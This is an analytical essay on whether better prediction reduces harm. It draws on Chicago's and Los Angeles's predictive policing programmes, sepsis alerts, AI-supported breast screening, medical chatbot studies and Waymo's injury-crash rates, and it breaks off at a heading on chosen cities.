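In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began estimating people's risk of shooting someone or being shot, and its Strategic Subject List ranked them by that risk. A small number of people account for much of a city's gun violence, so police who could identify them could offer help or a warning before a shooting. The department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) describes home visits in which officers, community members and service workers warned people that they risked death or prison and offered them social services.

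### How the scores worked

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model. The first used only two numbers, which measured a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims through co-arrests. If police once arrested Alan with Ben, and someone later killed Ben, Alan had a first-degree link. If police had arrested Alan with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Alan had a second-degree link. The model counted links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and made the estimated risk climb faster with each extra link. For people with many links, it produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. These odds were probably an artefact of that curve, and the developers capped the scores at "500+".

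The developers later found that a person's own recent record predicted risk better than what had happened to their associates. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs of the last two versions.

| Version | Main inputs | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2013 pilot) | Co-arrest links to homicide victims | 426 on the list |
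| 5 (in use by August 2016) | Times the person was a victim of a shooting or assault, age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, trend in criminal involvement, gang affiliation | about 399,000 |
| 6 (from January 2019) | The same, without drug arrests and gang affiliation | about 314,000 |

In 2016 the police said the model did not use "which gang" a person belonged to. Both statements can be true if version 5 recorded only whether someone was in a gang, but in that case the police had ruled out less than their statement suggested.

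The model scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. It did not score shooting survivors with no arrest record, because the department had no identification numbers for victims. In the year after the pilot began, about a fifth of Chicago's homicide victims had no criminal record, so no version of the model could have found them.

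### The 2013 pilot

In March 2013 headquarters sent the list of 426 people to the commanders of the city's 22 police districts. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), three of the RAND researchers who evaluated Shreveport's crime maps, report in *Predictions put into practice* that commanders got almost no guidance. Seven districts sent officers to find the people on their list, ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice them, and five did some of both. At 48 presentations to senior management, more than two-thirds of the speakers never mentioned the list. The advice managers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. Only one district sent letters and visited people together with a non-profit group, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone there received services.

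The department refused to choose the people on the list at random, but its staff had left off some people with high scores, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact. The weighted group provided about as much statistical information as 273 people. The people on the list still had somewhat higher scores than the weighted group, so the researchers adjusted for that difference.

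| Outcome over one year | Likelihood for listed people (1 = same as comparison group) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4–1.7 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.3–3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2–6.7 |
| Arrest for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.6–3.9 |

The list had no measurable protective effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful one. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect on shooting victims could be anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of three-quarters. After the list came out, the city's homicides fell by about four a month. But the researchers found similar or larger falls when they repeated the calculation with false start dates in the preceding six months, so the decline had begun earlier.

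The list did change how police treated people. Those on it were about 50 percent more likely to have an officer record a contact with them and nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the second figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The list may have helped to solve crimes, or it may have drawn suspicion to people who were already easy to suspect. Headquarters had also used its own intelligence to choose names, so it may have picked people whom detectives were already watching. The researchers doubt that the list made anyone more violent, though they had dates for only five of the nine shootings.

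### Why a correct score was not enough

Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. Even a programme that protected all 426 people perfectly would have saved three of those lives, plus any that listed people would otherwise have taken. A better model can raise that ceiling, but the number of shootings prevented depends on four things:

shootings prevented = people listed × their risk × share reached × share of the risk removed

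Better prediction raises only the second term, the risk of the people listed. If officers only stop and talk to them, the last term may be close to zero, and then even perfect prediction would prevent almost no violence. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles made the same point, that predicting crime accurately is not the same as reducing it, at the workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024).

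The score also gave officers little idea of what to do. Someone in a feud needs different help from someone with a gambling debt, and the first version did not separate people who threatened others from people in danger themselves. Hollywood (2024), in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, calls the Chicago models "operationally unsuitable" partly for this reason. The department also updated the scores too slowly, at intervals of months or years, when the danger can change quickly. The pilot's spreadsheet did not change during the evaluation.

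### The inspector general's review

When RAND published its results in August 2016, the department dismissed them as outdated because it was already using version 5, which it called more than three times as accurate as the version RAND had studied. Any developer who updates a model faster than researchers can study it can give this reply. The reply didn't address the main problem in Chicago, which was what police did with the list. The department could reasonably say that its home visits had improved since the pilot, but nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5.

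The scores were then not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. People who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people arrested for the first time had none. A few records showed criminal activity after the person's death.

Many officers misunderstood the list. About 16 percent of people with a version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95 percent were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from March 2015 they also wrote them into arrest reports. Prosecutors and other agencies could read those reports but had no guidance on what a score meant.

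A wrong or misleading score could harm the person it described. District commanders could use it to help choose people for tougher prosecution, and someone who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest. The model counted arrests even when they did not lead to a conviction, so a man who had been acquitted could get a higher score, then a warning visit, and then a heavier charge if he was arrested again. The Chicago Office of Inspector General did not count how often this happened. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for the models.

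### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police launched Operation LASER in 2011. Its designers promised to target violent offenders "with laser-like precision" and compared the programme to surgery that removes a tumour with little harm to the tissue around it. One part sent patrols to gun-crime hot spots. The other ranked "chronic offenders" with a points system: five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a violent crime, and one point for each relevant police contact. Officers could therefore raise the scores of people on the list by seeking them out, a feedback loop like the one in patrol data.

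The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found little precision in how officers chose people. Of eight police areas its staff visited, five took names from informal referrals, two ignored the points, and three included people arrested only for property crime. Two areas did nothing further with their lists, while another told patrol officers to try to contact people on its list every day. Most people on the lists had few or no contacts with police, often because officers could not find them. This probably limited both the harm and any benefit.

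LASER's research partner credited it with cutting homicides in the Newton area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime did not drop significantly in 18 other areas used for comparison. But the patrols and the list ran at the same time, so the figures don't show whether choosing people by points contributed to the fall. The department stopped using the list in August 2018 and ended the rest of the programme in April 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the police chief, Michel Moore, still argued that data-driven programmes had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years.

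### The case for better prediction

The Chicago Police Department's claim of a threefold improvement is plausible. In the pilot, 6.8 percent of listed people were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year, equivalent to about 10 percent over 18 months. The developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. However, if police treat listed people as suspects, they will arrest more of them for shootings, and the list will look more accurate without predicting any better.

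Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues avoided this problem in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) by predicting only who would be shot. They trained a model on Chicago police records for almost 644,000 people and tested it on a later period. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 percent were shot within 18 months, 106 times the city's average rate. The predictions did not overstate the average risk for Black men, but the model missed victims without police records.

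That is a remarkable result for such a rare event, but more than 80 percent of these people were not shot. Offering them jobs would cost money and do little harm, but police stops or tougher charges would harm several hundred people who were wrongly flagged. A programme that reached 55 percent of the 500 and halved their risk would spare about 23 people from being shot, around half a percent of the city's 4,244 shooting victims in that period. The researchers estimate that halving the risk for all 500 would justify spending up to $190,900 on each of them.

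Of the possible police responses, focused deterrence has the best evidence of being effective. Police and community partners meet people involved in violence, warn them that further violence will bring swift punishment, and offer to help them change their lives. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found 23 percent less crime on average, and 16 percent less in the nine randomised trials. They also found persistent problems in running the programmes as designed and keeping them going.

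These results support the kind of visit Chicago said it was making, but they are not evidence for its software. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the programmes in earlier reviews used police and community knowledge to choose people, not an algorithm, and the evaluations mostly measured crime across a whole area.

### Joining prediction to an effective response

A trial in Chicago has come closest to testing prediction and help together. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, studied READI, a programme that offered men 18 months of paid work with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change their reactions in dangerous situations. An algorithm nominated some of the men, outreach workers nominated others, and the rest came through screening at release from jail or prison. Researchers then randomly chose which of the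 2,456 men received an offer.

The nominated men were in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. The programme made no detectable difference to its main outcome, an average of three measures of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent among participants, but the fall was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes.

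Results were better among men whom outreach workers had nominated. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and their victimisations by 43 percent, though the second result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. These gains were concentrated among nominees the algorithm also rated high-risk. Outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept help, something arrest records don't show, and the algorithm may have identified those in the most danger. The researchers treat this pattern as exploratory, and the nominations were not random.

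In a stronger test, outreach workers and the algorithm would each select people, and researchers would randomly assign everyone selected to focused deterrence, a job programme or existing services. The researchers would count shootings, stops, arrests and heavier charges for everyone in the trial. They could see whether the score adds anything to the outreach workers' judgement, and whether police involvement does more good than harm.

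Accurate prediction would make such a trial much easier to run. By a rough calculation, detecting a halving of risk takes about 240 people per group if 17 percent would otherwise be shot, and about 5,200 per group in the wider population with recent police contact, where the figure is 0.9 percent. Both numbers assume that everyone accepts the offer, but only 55 percent did in READI.

### Rules and newer projects

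The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A police force could argue that its predictions are not based "solely" on profiling because an officer reviews every score. The ban concerns predicting offending, so on a plain reading it would not cover a model that predicts only who will be shot.

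Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The study examined whether official records could better identify people likely to kill. The ministry said the work was for research only. If so, nobody has acted on its predictions, so they have not prevented a killing or harmed anyone through a false alarm.

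Such a tool would be hard to use even if it predicted well. England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year. If a tool flagged 1,000 people and 20 of them went on to kill, it would be extraordinarily good at predicting such a rare crime, but 980 of its flags would be wrong. Officials would need a way to stop the 20 without harming the other 980.

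## Medical alerts, breast screening and chatbots

Medicine is a fairer test than policing of the claim that machine precision reduces harm. Hospitals usually have a treatment ready for the patients their software flags, and they record who dies. Chicago's police had a list of people in danger but no proven way to protect them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 percent rise in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

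Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model flagged 33 percent of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83 percent of the rest (its specificity).

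The base rate of sepsis was about 7 percent. With these three numbers, anyone can work out how many alerts were right in 10,000 hospital stays:

1. Sepsis occurs in 700 stays, and the model flags 33 percent of them, or 231.
2. The other 9,300 stays involve no sepsis, but the model flags 17 percent of them too, or 1,581.
3. Staff therefore get alerts for 1,812 patients, of whom 231, or 13 percent, have sepsis.

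The researchers reported 12 percent, and the small difference comes from rounding. Staff would have checked about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it, largely because few patients had sepsis. The system also gave no alert for 469 patients who did have it.

Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning, although he accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could flag patients whose treatment had already begun, which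 raises its AUC without helping them. AUCs in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which it trains on each hospital's past patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. In each system they set the threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

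| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis whom the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But a higher AUC does not always make alerts more reliable. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and a third of Oregon's false alarm rate, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

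The alert threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The 60 percent excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. With them included, the model gave advance warning in only about 42 percent of cases there.

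Epic says 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version's alerts saved lives, and call for research on this.

### A simpler alert in Saudi Arabia

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues did measure deaths, in a randomised trial of a much cruder alert on the wards of five Saudi hospitals. The alert went off when a patient showed at least two of the three signs in the qSOFA score (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. On a Brazilian ward, the same score predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of only 0.68, according to *Application of the qSOFA score and SIRS criteria to predict 30-day mortality*.

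The researchers first ran the alert silently on every ward, then made it visible to staff on a few wards at a time, in random order, until all the wards had it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits a hospital that plans to introduce a system everywhere anyway.

Within 90 days, 937 of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital (3.2 percent), as did 961 of the 30,613 on wards with silent alerts (3.1 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups and for changes over time, visible alerts were associated with a 15 percent lower risk of death (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 23 percent). HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported the adjusted result without qualification. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objected that the raw numbers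 showed no benefit.

The researchers had good reason to adjust, because in a stepped-wedge trial most patients with the new system arrive later than those without it. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first waves of Covid-19. About 12 percent of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid when they were admitted, compared with 5 percent on the other wards, and more of them had weakened immune systems. The raw comparison probably makes the alert look worse than it was, but the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model removed the effect of the pandemic.

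The figures on treatment suggest that 15 percent is too high. The trial's estimate of one death prevented for every 206 patients implies about 140 lives saved on the wards with visible alerts. Critical Care Reviews reports that 14 percent of the 4,299 patients who triggered an alert there got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7 percent of similar patients on the silent wards. During their stay, 81 percent got new antibiotics, compared with 72 percent. That is roughly 330 extra patients given fluids and 370 given antibiotics. Even if nobody got both, the alert would have had to save one life for every five extra treatments, which would be extraordinary. Some of the benefit could have come from treating patients sooner who would have been treated anyway, or from nurses watching flagged patients more closely. A smaller benefit seems most likely, though the trial doesn't rule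 out no benefit at all.

The alert may also have done harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment, to need an emergency resuscitation team, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. They were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure or to pick up drug-resistant bacteria. The pandemic might account for the harms if the adjustment didn't fully remove its effects, but that would also cast doubt on the estimate of lives saved, which came from the same kind of adjustment.

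#### Why a cruder tool could help more

The trial didn't compare qSOFA with Epic's model, so it can't show which would save more lives. It does suggest that, as with Chicago's list, better prediction saves lives only if someone acts on it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the Saudi alert went to both the patient's nurse and the doctor. The hospitals had trained them to respond and expected them to acknowledge the alert and record what they did. Nearly three-quarters of them acknowledged it.

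A crude alert can also be easier to act on. A nurse who learns that a patient's blood pressure has dropped can treat it, whether or not sepsis caused the drop. A risk score of 37 doesn't point to any particular problem. The number of alerts probably doesn't explain the difference, since the Saudi system flagged 15 percent of patients and Epic's first model flagged 18 percent in Michigan. A more accurate model with the same training and follow-up might well do better than qSOFA.

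### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

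Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The totals in the full results were 338 and 262 cancers. The rate of false positives, meaning women called back who turned out not to have cancer, was about 1.5 percent in both groups.

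#### Cancers between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group over two years.

The number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matters more than the number detected at screening, because finding more cancers doesn't always help. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can lead to surgery or drugs she didn't need. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive and harder to treat. If AI support catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should appear between screenings.

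In the trial, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the other group, but doctors found only 11 fewer afterwards. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random variation would typically produce a gap of about 28, so 65 is unlikely to be luck alone. Many of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never.

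Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The next rounds of screening should give better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI support caught dangerous ones early, while detection rates should barely change if the extra cancers were harmless.

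Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. But like the detection count, it can rise because screening finds more harmless cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78 percent, even if all of them were harmless.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12 percent. The 95 percent range runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the difference could be chance. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show something more modest, that AI support raises the interval cancer rate by no more than 20 percent. The trial met that standard narrowly. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a 12 percent fall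 would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

A fall of that size is plausible, though. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, or 19 to 28 of the 93 in the comparison group. Avoiding 11 would be a large share of the cancers that better reading could catch. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59.

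The interval cancer rate is a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Live Science that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of them. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports that a British trial found a smaller gain in detection, of 10.4 percent.

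MASAI is good evidence that radiologists using AI can do far fewer mammogram readings without missing many more dangerous cancers, and the extra detections probably help some women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says many Swedish regions have begun using the method. It fits easily into existing care because a radiologist still reads every image and women with suspicious scans go on to the same tests.

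### Chatbots and the public

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often have no professional to check the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use.

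Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than people who used their normal sources.

Users left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot suggested the right condition among several, they often didn't pick it. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might fix these problems, but one with more medical knowledge would not, since a score of 94.9 percent leaves little room to improve.

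The three chatbots date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the exact figures are out of date. The participants were also not ill. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to persist, but they may be frightened or confused.

Chatbots' answers can also be dangerous. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study in which doctors rated between 5 and 13 percent of chatbots' replies to 222 patient questions as unsafe. The study tested versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.

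### Advice to doctors

Language models have done so well on tests of medical knowledge, such as licensing exam questions, that these tests no longer separate the best models. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure whether the models' advice could hurt patients. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case has ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice.

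Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm they would do. An action counted as potentially severe harm only if all three raters agreed. The benchmark penalises models for recommending dangerous actions and for omitting essential ones. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting the cancer and allergy specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, which was an error according to the specialists' ratings.

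The researchers tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer, running most of the tests in May and June 2026. In their main comparison of 20 notable models and the four tools, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to notice because an incomplete plan can look complete. All the models did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details. Newer models have come out since, and the researchers keep a public leaderboard for them.

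These percentages don't measure injuries, since no patient followed the advice. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it. A doctor reading the plan would probably have filled in some of those gaps. The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any model. So a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist might be better off with even a flawed model.

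#### Doctors with and without AI

For most patients, the alternative to a chatbot is a doctor, so Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 American doctors who did not specialise in the cases' fields. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than the plans the leading models wrote on their own.

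The doctors sent GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Plans combining the doctors' own ideas with everything the model recommended would have outscored both the doctors' plans and the model's. The British volunteers also lost some of what a chatbot offered, but only the doctors did better with its help, perhaps because they knew which details to give and could recognise a good answer. The trial measured written plans, so it can't show whether patients would have been healthier.

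The researchers also had models review each other's advice. On average, review by a model from a different company improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, presumably because models from different companies make different mistakes. But the strength of the last reviewer mattered more than the mix of companies, and a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse.

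## Driverless taxis and injury crashes

Harm from driverless taxis is better documented in public than harm from most hospital alerts or any targeting system. American operators must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, also publishes how far its cars have driven. Anyone can therefore calculate Waymo's rate of harm per mile and compare it with the rate for human drivers.

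By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

### Why earlier measures were poor guides

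Before the cars had driven enough miles for a useful crash count, developers had to rely on proxies, such as the share of pedestrians that the detection software finds in test images. That share is an imperfect proxy because missing a pedestrian in one video frame rarely matters if the software finds the person in the next, and a car that detects everyone can still do the wrong thing.

*TeraSim* (2025), a paper about a traffic simulator, shows how far apart detection and safety can be. The researchers took the planning module of Autoware Universe, a free driving program, and gave it perfect information about traffic lights and everything around the car. It still crashed about once every 240 simulated miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. (The result says nothing about Waymo's own planner.)

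Companies also counted how often a safety driver took over from the software during tests. That number depends on the driver's caution as much as on the car, because a nervous driver takes over early, and many of those takeovers don't prevent a crash. A company could lower its count by choosing easier streets, or by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous. The measure also can't be used for cars that run without a safety driver.

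### Expected and observed crashes

Waymo counts an injury crash if anyone involved reported an injury, inside or outside its car and whoever was at fault. Its rate is 0.67 per million miles, and its estimate for human drivers is 3.77. Multiplying each rate by the mileage gives the number of crashes:

- expected at the human rate: 3.77 × 271.3 = about 1,023
- observed: 0.67 × 271.3 = about 182

The difference is 841 crashes, or 82 percent. The same method works for the other outcomes.

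| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are rough calculations from the counts. They allow only for luck in Waymo's numbers and not for errors in the human rate.

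The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was only about half for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo researchers had published a peer-reviewed version of this analysis at 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of it gives very similar reductions, including 96 percent for injury crashes at intersections.

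### How the human rate was built

Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

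Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68 to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

Waymo's last adjustment is for location. Its cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often, so the company weights the human crash rate towards the areas its cars use most. The effect is hard to see from Waymo's figures alone, but an outside study allows an estimate.

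#### A check by insurers' researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies had reported between 2021 and 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent.

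Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower (range 60 to 75 percent) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The two studies agree partly by coincidence, because they use very different crash rates for human drivers. The table compares them in injury crashes per million miles. The second column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS figures.

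| Area | Human drivers, IIHS | With unreported crashes added | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is still 3.6 times as high after the correction, and the most likely reason is the weighting by location. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 expected crashes. If its rate were 1.87, the expected total would be about 625 and the reduction would be 71 percent.

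Waymo's figure is probably closer to the truth, since the IIHS region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate at the time. But these choices only affect whether the reduction is nearer 70 or 80 percent.

### Objections and replies

Waymo's staff designed the comparison and wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind it. They have published the crash list, the mileage by area and the human-driver data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a real check but not a fully independent one, because it relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that companies had written and often partly redacted. Two of its three researchers had also earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for such studies.

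Insurance claims provide another check because they reflect who was liable. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, so the age of the average car explains little of the gap.

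#### Empty cars

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody inside. A crash with no passengers has fewer people to injure, so empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent. So empty cars may explain a little of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in crashes.

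#### A low bar

The human average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) criticised it as far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". For measuring harm, though, the average driver is the right comparison if Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers. Some would have gone with a taxi driver, who may be better or worse than average. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes are good enough to find out.

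#### Chosen cities

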